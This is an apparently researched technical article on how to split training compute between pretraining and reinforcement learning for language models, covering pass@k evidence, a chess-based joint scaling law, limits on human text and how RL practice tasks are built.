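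### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

A model that solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts is not very useful for that problem. RL could raise that success rate, or it could teach the model to solve problems it never solved before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the RL of the time did only the first.

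Their test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is 92%, so a large *k* reveals abilities that the model rarely shows. In mathematics, programming and problems with images, the base models matched their RL-trained versions after tens or hundreds of attempts and then scored higher. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. If RL had added abilities, the trained models should have stayed ahead however large *k* was.

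The gap grew with training. The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters did on competition mathematics problems outside its training set.

| RL updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model could solve 23 and the RL-trained model 19, all of which the base model could also solve. But a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts (*k*), so a small model can learn new methods from a stronger teacher.

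A model given hundreds of attempts might guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. Of the hardest AIME problems the model solved, they could judge six, and they found at least one sound solution for five of those. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a guessed program would seldom pass every test.

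A better objection is that the training was small and narrow. The 450 updates used about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero used. They also made about 29 passes through only 2,000 training problems, slightly more repetition than Tan and colleagues found safe. Overfitting could explain some of the decline in the table, but not all, since pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%. The paper does not establish whether much longer training would reverse the result.

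Other experiments have found that RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. Khatri and colleagues describe one, ProRL, in which about 2,000 updates on a mix of reasoning tasks led a small model to strategies beyond those of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for RL with a curriculum, a planned order of training tasks.

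Cheng and colleagues saw both effects, sometimes in the same model. RL on mathematics most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue's group had found. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

They explain this by a shift in how often the model uses each strategy. Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts. Without teaching the model a new strategy, RL can make such a problem solvable within 1,024 attempts by favoring the strategy it needs, or unsolvable within that limit by favoring another. In a sample of 240 questions, the number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after RL, yet about 13% of the trained model's responses used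 a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. Some of those strategies would presumably have appeared if the base model had made more attempts.

The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. Even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts, so no finite test can prove that a base model lacks an ability. The practical question is whether RL makes a problem solvable in a reasonable number of attempts. The BoxNet result shows that it can, and Yue's results show that it can also make a problem take too many attempts. The rise in Muse Spark's best-of-16 scores during training doesn't settle the dispute, because Yue's base models often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models.

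Whether RL can only make existing abilities reliable or can also bring new problems within reach affects how far developers should shift compute to it. If it can only make existing abilities reliable, the base model's pass@k at a large *k* is roughly the most that RL can achieve, and compute beyond that point should go to a better base model. RL could still improve results substantially before reaching that limit. In Yue's main comparison, six RL algorithms all left pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. If RL can also bring new problems within reach, further training can build on each success, and a much larger RL share could be worthwhile.

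The distinction matters less for long tasks. As in the earlier example of a 1,000-step task, a small gain in reliability at each step can make the whole task feasible, even if the model learns no new kind of step. Yue's group tested single answers, not long work with tools, and suggested that such interaction might help RL go further. Their results are therefore weak evidence against a high RL share for models that do long tasks.

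### The missing comparison with pretraining

Experiments with a fixed base model can't determine the best split, because they measure the return on only one of the two uses of compute. If a developer has a fixed total and wants the highest score, the best split (unless it is all of one kind) is where a little more compute would help equally in either place:

gain per extra FLOP of RL = gain per extra FLOP of pretraining.

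These experiments estimate the return on additional reinforcement learning compute. In the 100,000-chip-hour run, for example, the second half added at most 3 percentage points. That is a low return, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same compute would have produced a larger gain in pretraining.

Developers can't work out how to divide compute between pretraining and RL by adding a pretraining curve from another study, because more pretraining also changes how much a model gains from RL. It may raise the RL curve's ceiling, let the model reach the curve's midpoint with less RL compute, or make the curve steeper. The comparison between Llama 4 Scout and the smaller model suggests that these effects are large, but the two models differ in design as well as size, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain them. Khatri and colleagues describe a scaling law that includes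 pretraining compute as a natural next step. Finding one requires training many base models and then running RL on each, as researchers have since done with small models that play chess.

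## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games, trained them further with RL on chess puzzles, and compared many ways of dividing compute between the two. The best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget, but only to about 30%. Experiments on language models mostly confirm that better pretraining improves the results of later RL, but none measures the best split.

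### The chess experiment

Chess avoids the main obstacles to varying pretraining and RL together. Doing this with large language models would cost far too much, and web text is so mixed that researchers can't easily tell in which stage a model learned something. Human chess games are plentiful and uniform, and a program can check any move exactly. The vocabulary has only 81 tokens, and even small models learn to play passably, so Shen and colleagues could complete dozens of full training runs.

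The models first learned to predict the next token in games that people played on the chess website Lichess in 2022. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as check. The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.

A short round of fine-tuning then taught the models to reason before they moved. The reasoning was a wordless list of ways the game might continue. Another pretrained chess model proposed these continuations, and the models being fine-tuned learned to pick the best one as their answer.

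The last training stage was RL on about 62,000 puzzles. Each puzzle starts from a position with a single best line of play. The model makes a move, and if the move is right, the environment plays the opponent's reply and the model moves again. The reward is 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO, with 8 attempts per puzzle and 256 puzzles per update. The longest runs lasted 5,000 updates and went through the puzzles about 20 times, slightly less repetition than Tan and colleagues had found harmless in mathematics.

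For RL, the researchers chose models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Each size had several levels of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. They counted RL compute as 10 FLOP per parameter per token, including the reference copy of the model.

### How the best split changed with the budget

With model size and total compute fixed, more pretraining gives RL a better starting point but leaves less compute for it. Shen and colleagues looked for the split with the highest pass@1 at each compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best split rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, RL on a weakly pretrained model gained too little to make up for the missing pretraining. The model was already well pretrained at larger budgets, so pretraining on more games helped less and less.

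The 20-million-parameter result probably exaggerates the trend, because a developer with a bigger budget would normally train a bigger model. When model size is fixed, pretraining soon reaches diminishing returns, and RL is the only other use for the compute. The researchers therefore used a formula fitted to their results to search for the best model size as well as the best RL share. The best RL share was then about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does. Based on their pretraining results, that increase in size corresponds to roughly 60 times more compute, so the RL share rose by only 8 percentage points over that range.

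A fairly wide range of splits between pretraining and RL came within half a percentage point of the highest predicted score. The whole range moved toward RL as compute grew, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact best split.

All these shares are in FLOP. RL's share of chip-hours would probably be much higher. For the 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 RL updates took about 160 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Even if every response had reached the length cap, the chips would have run at less than 2% of their peak speed.

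The results change when a model gets 16 attempts at each puzzle. RL raised the smallest model's pass@16, mostly at the start of training, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and additional pretraining was often a better use of the compute. The way RL changed the models' move probabilities helps explain this. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the model more likely to choose correct moves it already preferred. On hard ones, it brought some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made the model more confident in wrong moves. These results give some support to both sides of the dispute over whether RL adds abilities. A developer that plans to generate many answers and check them automatically should probably put less compute into RL than one whose users see a single answer.

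### The joint scaling law

To predict results for combinations they had not trained, Shen and colleagues fitted one formula to all 36 runs:

score = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × log₁₀(*Q* / *Q*₀).

The score is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. *L* is the pretraining loss, measured on games held back from training. *N* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of pretraining tokens and *Q* is the RL compute. *Q*₀ is a reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The function *f* gives the score at *Q*₀, and *g* gives how many points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

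The fitted form of *f* is

*f*(*L*) = 0.03 + 130 × *e*^(−12.85 *L*).

Small differences in pretraining loss therefore make a large difference to the score after RL. If pretraining lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.45, the predicted score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL rises from 24% to 43%. Loss also became a better predictor of score as RL went on, with the rank correlation between them rising from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. At 0.99, ranking the models by loss would give almost the same order as ranking them by score.

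The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the smallest models never received 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The researchers estimated their scores at that level by extending the fitted lines. For a model with 20 million parameters, 5,000 updates take less than 10¹⁹ FLOP even when every response reaches the cap.

The slope *g* has the form

*g*(*N*, *T*) = constant + *β* log₁₀ *T* + *γ* log₁₀ *N*,

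with *β* around 0.017 and *γ* around 0.01, though *γ* varies a lot when the researchers leave out one size of model and fit again. With ten times more pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 1.7 more points than before. A larger model also learns somewhat faster from RL, but the amount of pretraining data matters more.

Pretraining thus helps twice, by raising the score at a given amount of RL and by making further RL more productive.

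The researchers tested the formula by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points, or 1.0 when they used the run's measured pretraining loss instead of a predicted one. When they left out every run of the 680-million-parameter model and predicted those from smaller models, the error was 4.8 points. This last test is the most relevant for extrapolation, but it covers only about a 3.5-fold increase in model size.

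### A simple formula for the best split

A simpler formula shows what the best split depends on. Suppose the score rises by the same number of points every time pretraining compute *P* doubles, and by another fixed number every time RL compute *Q* doubles:

score = constant + *a* log *P* + *b* log *Q*.

With natural logarithms, one more FLOP of pretraining raises the score by *a*/*P*, and one more FLOP of RL raises it by *b*/*Q*. At the best split the two are equal:

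*a*/*P* = *b*/*Q*, and therefore RL share = *Q* / (*P* + *Q*) = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Under this formula, the best RL share does not depend on the total budget, so a developer should keep the same share at every scale.

Ord's exchange rate gives a value for *b*/*a*. If 1,000,000 times more RL is worth as much as 100 times more pretraining, then

*b* log 10⁶ = *a* log 10², so *b* = *a*/3, and the best RL share is 25%.

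The 25% figure illustrates what Ord's rate implies, but Ord does not give it himself. It holds only if both curves stay straight and the two stages contribute separately, which the chess results contradict.

The formula also shows how RL could have been an excellent investment, as Ord says it was, despite its shallow slope. At Ord's rate, when RL is 1% of training compute, an extra FLOP of RL raises the score 33 times as much as an extra FLOP of pretraining. At 25%, the two raise it equally. At 50%, the level xAI suggested for Grok 4, an extra FLOP of RL raises the score only a third as much as one of pretraining.

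The million-fold rate is very uncertain, but the best share is much less uncertain because it depends on the logarithm of the rate. The table applies the same formula to the other rates from the discussion of Ord's estimate.

| RL increase worth 100× more pretraining | Where the rate comes from | Best RL share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | Ord's rate with an RL slope twice as steep, as in Epoch AI's reply | 40% |
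| 10,000× | Low end of Epoch AI's range for training and inference | 33% |
| 43,000× | MIRI's comparison on GPQA Diamond | 30% |
| 1,000,000× | Ord | 25% |
| 100,000,000× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 20% |

The exchange rates differ by a factor of 100,000, but the best share only doubles. The agreement between Ord's 25% and the chess study's 20% to 28% is therefore weak evidence for either, because many quite different exchange rates would have produced a similar number.

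Missing the best split by a moderate amount requires little extra compute. At Ord's rate, a developer that divided compute equally between pretraining and RL would need about 14% more in total to match the score of a 25% RL share. With a 5% RL share, it would need 25% more. Large errors require much more, about 1.8 times as much compute for a 1% share and 2.5 times for an 85% share. These figures assume that the developer pays for its own pretraining.

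### Why the best share rises in chess

If *a* and *b* are the gains from proportional increases in pretraining and RL compute at a given budget and model size, the best RL share in the chess results is still *b* / (*a* + *b*). But the two gains change as the budget grows, so the best share changes too.

As a model of fixed size is pretrained on more games, the return to further pretraining falls and the return to RL rises, and both changes favor RL. Part of the pretraining loss comes from having seen too few games. By the study's fit, ten times as many tokens reduce that part to about a fifth, so the next tenfold increase removes only about a fifth as much loss. The rest of the loss comes from the model's limited size and the unpredictability of human moves, and more games don't reduce it. The return to RL rises because the slope *g* increases with the number of pretraining tokens.

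A weaker effect favors pretraining, which steepens the RL slope. The more RL a developer does, the more it benefits from a steeper slope. Letting the model grow also keeps pretraining useful for longer, which is probably why RL's share rises more slowly when the researchers allow model size to change.

The best RL share may not keep rising with the budget. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) study a mathematical model of training simple enough to solve mostly with equations. In their model, the best RL share falls over some range of budgets instead of rising steadily.

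The paper models training in three stages. Pretraining finds which features of the data carry useful information, and those features then stay fixed. Fine-tuning gives feedback on each decision separately, but some of its labels are wrong. RL gives a reward only if every decision in a sequence is right. Random guessing gets six yes-or-no decisions right only 1 time in 64, so RL starts slowly and speeds up as the model improves. Noisier fine-tuning labels make it worthwhile to move compute to RL.

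More RL can't recover information that pretraining missed. The lowest error RL can reach falls with the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving that error takes four times as much data. The best RL share can fall, which may be because only more pretraining helps once RL has nearly reached this limit. The limit is probably less strict in practice, since real RL can change a model's features. But the example shows that a rising share in one range of budgets is poor evidence about the next range.

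### Why the chess law can't set the split for a frontier model

The chess law approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve with a straight line. Shen and colleagues chose this form because most of their runs stopped well before the scores leveled off. Beyond that range, the line keeps rising, and the slope *g* keeps growing as models see more data.

This can produce predicted scores above 100%. For a chess model with as many active parameters and pretraining tokens as DeepSeek-V3 and an RL share of 25%, the RL compute would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, four tenfold increases above the reference. By the study's fit, the loss can't fall below 0.412, so *f* can't exceed 68%. If the largest chess models in the experiment gained 4 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, the extra tokens and parameters would raise that gain to about 11 points, and four such increases would add 44. With *f* at its 68%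 limit, the predicted score would be 112%.

The experiments were also much smaller. The researchers searched for the best split at total budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. Compared with the largest of these budgets, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 3,000 times as much compute, and Composer 2.5's training used at least 20,000 times as much. If ceilings matter at that scale, the law leaves out the main thing that would stop the RL share from rising. The 20-million-parameter models did train long enough for the researchers to estimate ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

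A chess model also doesn't need to learn history, medicine or fluent writing, which account for much of the compute used to pretrain language models, and every chess puzzle has an exact answer. These differences should make RL look better than it would for a general-purpose model. But the chess models' loss fell much faster with additional data than language models' loss usually does, which makes pretraining look better. Nobody can say in advance which of these differences matters more.

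The fine-tuning software also failed to apply an adjustment that helps models handle longer sequences than they saw in pretraining. Applying it improved the fine-tuned models, especially the small ones, so the published comparison between sizes probably slightly understates the relative performance of small models.

### Evidence from language models

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They took 14 versions of the model, pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and gave each the same fine-tuning followed by RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. As in chess, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the RL slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. These results support the interaction between the stages. But they tested only one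 model size and did not search for the best split, so it remains unknown whether the best RL share for mathematics is near 20% to 28%.

Cursor found the same relationship in programming, with a much larger model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a test on an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Cursor gave it three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, each followed by a little fine-tuning and an identical RL run. Versions with lower loss on code before RL earned higher reward after a fixed number of RL updates. Rush calls the effect of better base knowledge reliable, but three data points are weak support for that claim. The test also held RL constant and let the total compute grow, so it can't show whether the additional pretraining helped more than using the same compute for additional RL would have.

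In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, varying every stage in turn, and found that the benefit of more pretraining was limited. For the smaller model, increasing general pretraining to about 80 billion tokens, or 80 per parameter, improved mathematics scores after RL, but further pretraining hardly helped. Some scores on reasoning tests outside mathematics fell when pretraining went beyond 160 billion tokens.

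Shen and colleagues offer an explanation for the plateau. If the score after RL depends on pretraining loss, it must level off when the loss does. This can't explain the falling scores, because their law always predicts a better result from a lower loss. Scores may fall because too much general pretraining makes a model harder to change later.

The plateau belongs to a model of a given size and doesn't mean that pretraining compute in general has stopped helping. Qi and colleagues report these mathematics scores after RL, with one attempt per problem:

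| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | Relative pretraining compute | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 1 | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 2 | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 4 | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 4 | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 8 | 27.8% |

The larger model did worse than the smaller one when both had the same pretraining compute, but far better when it was trained on twice as many tokens. A developer that tested only the 1-billion-parameter model might conclude that more pretraining was pointless and move the compute to RL too soon.

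Continued pretraining also affects how much a model gains from RL. All the models in the table had 50 billion tokens of it, mostly mathematics. Without that stage, models sometimes performed worse after RL than after fine-tuning alone. The gain from RL grew with the amount of mathematical text, then leveled off at roughly 32 billion tokens. With more RL on the same model, pass@1 stopped improving after 8 to 16 passes through the problems, and pass@16 began to fall after 4.

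Better pretraining can also reduce the gain from RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many difficult problems a model saw in pretraining. More of them always improved the final score, but RL added the most when pretraining had included a limited number, and little when pretraining already covered much of the task. In one case, where a fifth of the pretraining problems took 7 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 percentage points.

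This fits the chess results if RL helps most on tasks that the model already solves some of the time. On the easiest puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that RL slopes shrank for their largest models because those models were already close to a perfect score. The best RL share for a frontier model therefore depends on how hard its target tasks are for the base model, and it changes whenever developers move to harder tasks.

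### Starting RL before pretraining ends

In all of these experiments, RL comes after pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early RL could begin. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, saved copies during pretraining and ran RL on each copy.

RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size, RL raised pass@1 on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as the usual approach of fine-tuning on a worked solution to each problem before RL.

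But starting RL that early was risky. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve at all, depending only on the random seed, and the headline results exclude those runs. RL was also less effective on MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining substantially increased the gain from RL on MATH, while enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain from RL. The additional text took only 20% more pretraining compute, and the larger model took four times as much. A developer that wants more from RL may therefore do better to change the pretraining data than to change how compute is split between pretraining and RL.

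The early copies may have been at a disadvantage, because developers normally reduce the size of the updates toward the end of pretraining and a copy saved midway misses that stage. Qi and colleagues compared such copies with models whose full training run was planned for the same number of tokens. At 40 billion tokens, after identical fine-tuning, pass@16 on the easiest MATH problems was 9% for the unfinished copy and 18% for the finished model. RL might therefore work after even fewer tokens on models that have completed a short pretraining run.

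These results don't show that developers should stop pretraining early, because Bansal and colleagues trained every run until it stopped improving and did not hold total compute fixed. They also found that copies with a higher pass@k before RL generally scored higher after it, so RL on a weak model is a poor substitute for more pretraining. The results matter more for developers who want to alternate between pretraining and RL. If RL works partway through pretraining, they can try it on an early copy, see which skills it lacks, and choose the remaining pretraining text to teach them.

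In these experiments, RL did little harm to what the model had already learned. Greater harm would make alternating harder. On six tests outside mathematics, fine-tuning lowered scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. RL directly on the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When RL followed fine-tuning on the same problems, pass@32 fell slightly. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning causes the narrowing that Yue's group had blamed on RL. However, 32 attempts are too few to rule out a decline at the much larger numbers of attempts that Yue's group used.

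Bansal and colleagues also tried both kinds of training at once, applying the average of an RL update and an update from worked solutions at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one worked solution per problem. It also preserved the model's general abilities, but pass@1 was lower than with RL or fine-tuning alone.

Other researchers have used RL within pretraining. In the methods that Bansal and colleagues describe, a model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token or sentence of an ordinary document, and the prediction is checked against the document. This training needs no answer keys or specially built tasks. It also means that RL's share of compute doesn't reliably show where the training data came from. A developer could report that most of its compute went into RL even though nearly everything the model learned came from human text.

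## Limits on the supply of human text and of practice tasks

The experiments that varied both stages used small models, so they always had enough human text or chess games for pretraining. A frontier developer may run out of good text or good practice tasks before it runs out of compute. A shortage of either would give it a reason to shift compute to the other stage.

With Ord's exchange rate, the simple formula for the best split gives RL 25% of training compute. If a text shortage halved the gain from a proportional increase in pretraining compute, RL's best share would rise to 40%. If a task shortage halved the gain from RL instead, it would fall to 14%. If both happened, the share would stay at 25%, but both kinds of training would yield smaller gains.

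### How much human text there is

The standard estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, heavily revised in 2024). They took Google's index to hold about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

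Much of that text is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of it without hurting performance much, leaving roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They then multiplied this by 2 to 5, because training a model on the same text more than once can be useful. Epoch AI, where several of them worked, puts the resulting effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

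The 2024 version of "Will we run out of data?" forecast that a single training run would use the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers trained somewhat smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, the date would be 2027. These dates depend a lot on method. The 2022 version forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The revision moved that to 2028, mainly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections such as books, and that models can usefully train on the same text more than once.

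No comparable estimate seems to have replaced theirs, but newer compute figures can update the date. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that pretraining compute grows by a factor of 4 a year and web text by a factor of 1.03. At that pace, a training run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2029, roughly when *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out. If much of GPT-6 Astra's compute went to RL, pretraining would reach that level later.

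Some kinds of text are already scarce. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the same percentage holds for tokens, the indexed web contains about 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026), which relays a story from 404 Media, reports that AI companies are buying printed books from before 2022, in lots of 1,000 to 1 million, because they contain no AI-generated text. A million books of 100,000 words each would come to only 125 billion tokens, so these purchases would add little to the size of a dataset, though they can improve its quality.

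Larger additions are possible but have serious drawbacks. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of text. Training on all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would gravely violate users' privacy, and the text is divided among rival companies.

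### How much text a large run needs

For a conventional model, in which every parameter works on every token, the usual rule is that pretraining makes the best use of compute at about 20 tokens per parameter. Let *C* be pretraining compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Then *C* = 6*ND* and *N* = *D*/20, so

*D* = √(20*C*/6).

At 10²⁷ FLOP, this gives 58 trillion tokens and a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. At 10²⁸ FLOP, it gives 183 trillion tokens and 9.1 trillion parameters. Ten times the compute requires only about 3.2 times the text because the model also grows.

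Developers often train models on far more tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. The table shows what different ratios would require.

| Tokens per active parameter | At 10²⁷ FLOP | At 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the usual rule | 58 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 100, five times the rule | 129 trillion | 408 trillion |
| 400, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 258 trillion | 816 trillion |

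If 50 to 200 trillion tokens of human text are usable, a 10²⁷ FLOP training run that follows the usual ratio of tokens to parameters would face little shortage of data. At DeepSeek's higher ratio, the same run would use the entire stock between one and five times, and a 10²⁸ FLOP run would use it between 4 and 16 times. Nobody has published the best ratio for a mixture-of-experts model of that size, and uncertainty about the ratio affects these estimates more than uncertainty about compute does.

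A developer also has to collect the text before training on it. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens of human material for MAI-Thinking-1 and processed each source itself. Under the usual rule, that is enough text for a single-pass training run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If four passes were as good as four times as much text, it would be enough for 16 times as much compute, or 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Getting more from the same text

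Training on the same text up to four times seems to be nearly as good as training on an equal amount of new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues that found this, and in which further passes soon helped much less.

Kim and colleagues tested what happens well beyond that point. They limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. With standard settings, more passes and larger models eventually made results worse because the models memorized their training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

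Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters toward zero, fixed this. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it larger models always did better. But the gains shrank quickly. A formula fitted to the results gives a loss of 3.60 at 300 million parameters, 3.47 at 1.4 billion, and 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

The researchers got better results with an ensemble. They trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. Three of these models together beat the limit for a single model of any size, perhaps because each had learned different features of the text. The researchers then combined the two methods, extrapolated to unlimited compute, and estimated that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. A single small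 model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement, so users wouldn't need to run many models at once.

In a test closer to what developers do, the researchers gave an existing model further training on mathematical text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on the full 73 billion, thus needing 17.5 times less data. However, the subject was narrow, and the test did not involve training a base model from scratch.

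These methods use a lot of pretraining compute. Kim and colleagues trained each 300-million-parameter model for 16 passes over the text, so an ensemble of eight takes 128 times as much compute as training one model on the text once. A developer short of text can therefore keep using compute for pretraining at a lower return, and should move it to RL only if the return there is higher.

Time could be a tighter limit than compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best results on repeated text also depend on batch size (the amount of text used for each update), and that the best recipe can require an impractical number of sequential updates. Each update starts from the result of the last, so adding chips doesn't remove this limit. *q0* (2026) looks for a substitute for ensembles that needs less compute, by combining snapshots from one training run instead of training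 every member separately.

These experiments are tiny. The largest models in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* have 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest dataset has 3 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth the size of Microsoft AI's. None of the paper's models uses a mixture of experts. Kim and colleagues predict that their savings will persist with more text, but applying the fivefold saving to 30 trillion tokens means extrapolating from a dataset 150,000 times smaller.

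Another way to stretch text is to have a model rewrite it. Moonshot tested this in 2025 while developing Kimi K2. A model trained for ten passes over encyclopedia text answered about 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with about 29% after one pass over ten rewritings of the same text. So varied wording helps a model absorb facts, but rewriting can't add new ones. Villalobos and colleagues describe the evidence on model-written text as mixed. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can drift from how people write, though mixing in human text reduces this drift. Model-written text works best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check it.

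More efficient pretraining may not reduce the amount of text a developer needs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. A developer that wanted only that level of ability would probably need less text too. But a developer that kept its budget at 10²⁷ FLOP to train a better model would still need 58 trillion tokens under the usual rule.

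### How developers make practice tasks

Human text already exists, while somebody has to build each RL environment. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives an unusually full account of how, covering about 85,000 tasks:

| Kind of task | Number | Where the tasks came from |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Written by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Taken from GitHub |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Collected |
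| General work with tools | 4,417 | Written by models, in 1,827 synthetic environments |

For the software tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of problem reports from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, along with the changes that fixed them. A model then installed each program so that its tests would run. DeepSeek kept a task only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had been passing. This produced tens of thousands of usable environments from millions of candidates.

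The 1,827 synthetic environments required more invention. A model picks a kind of task, such as planning a trip, fills a small database with information from the web, and writes tools to search the database. Then it writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks solutions, and corrects them until the solution passes the check. It then makes the task harder in steps, adding tools where necessary. In one finished task, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and a meal budget that depends on the hotel's price. Such a plan is easy to check but takes a long search to find.

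The tasks were hard enough to be useful. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek's earlier model solved 12% and the best closed model solved 62%.

Cursor said it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, which came two months earlier. This suggests that the supply of tasks can grow very quickly when a program can check the work. However, Cursor did not say how many tasks it used, and all of them were in software.

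### Why a task stops being useful

A group of attempts teaches the model nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If the model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both outcomes is

1 − *pᴳ* − (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

The chance that 16 attempts at a task include both successes and failures is nearly 100% if the model solves the task half the time, 81% at a success rate of 10%, 15% at 1% and under 2% at 0.1%. The chance falls in the same way as the success rate rises to 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Training therefore uses up easy tasks. Once a task's success rate has risen from 50% to 99%, about 85% of its groups of 16 attempts are wasted because every attempt succeeds.

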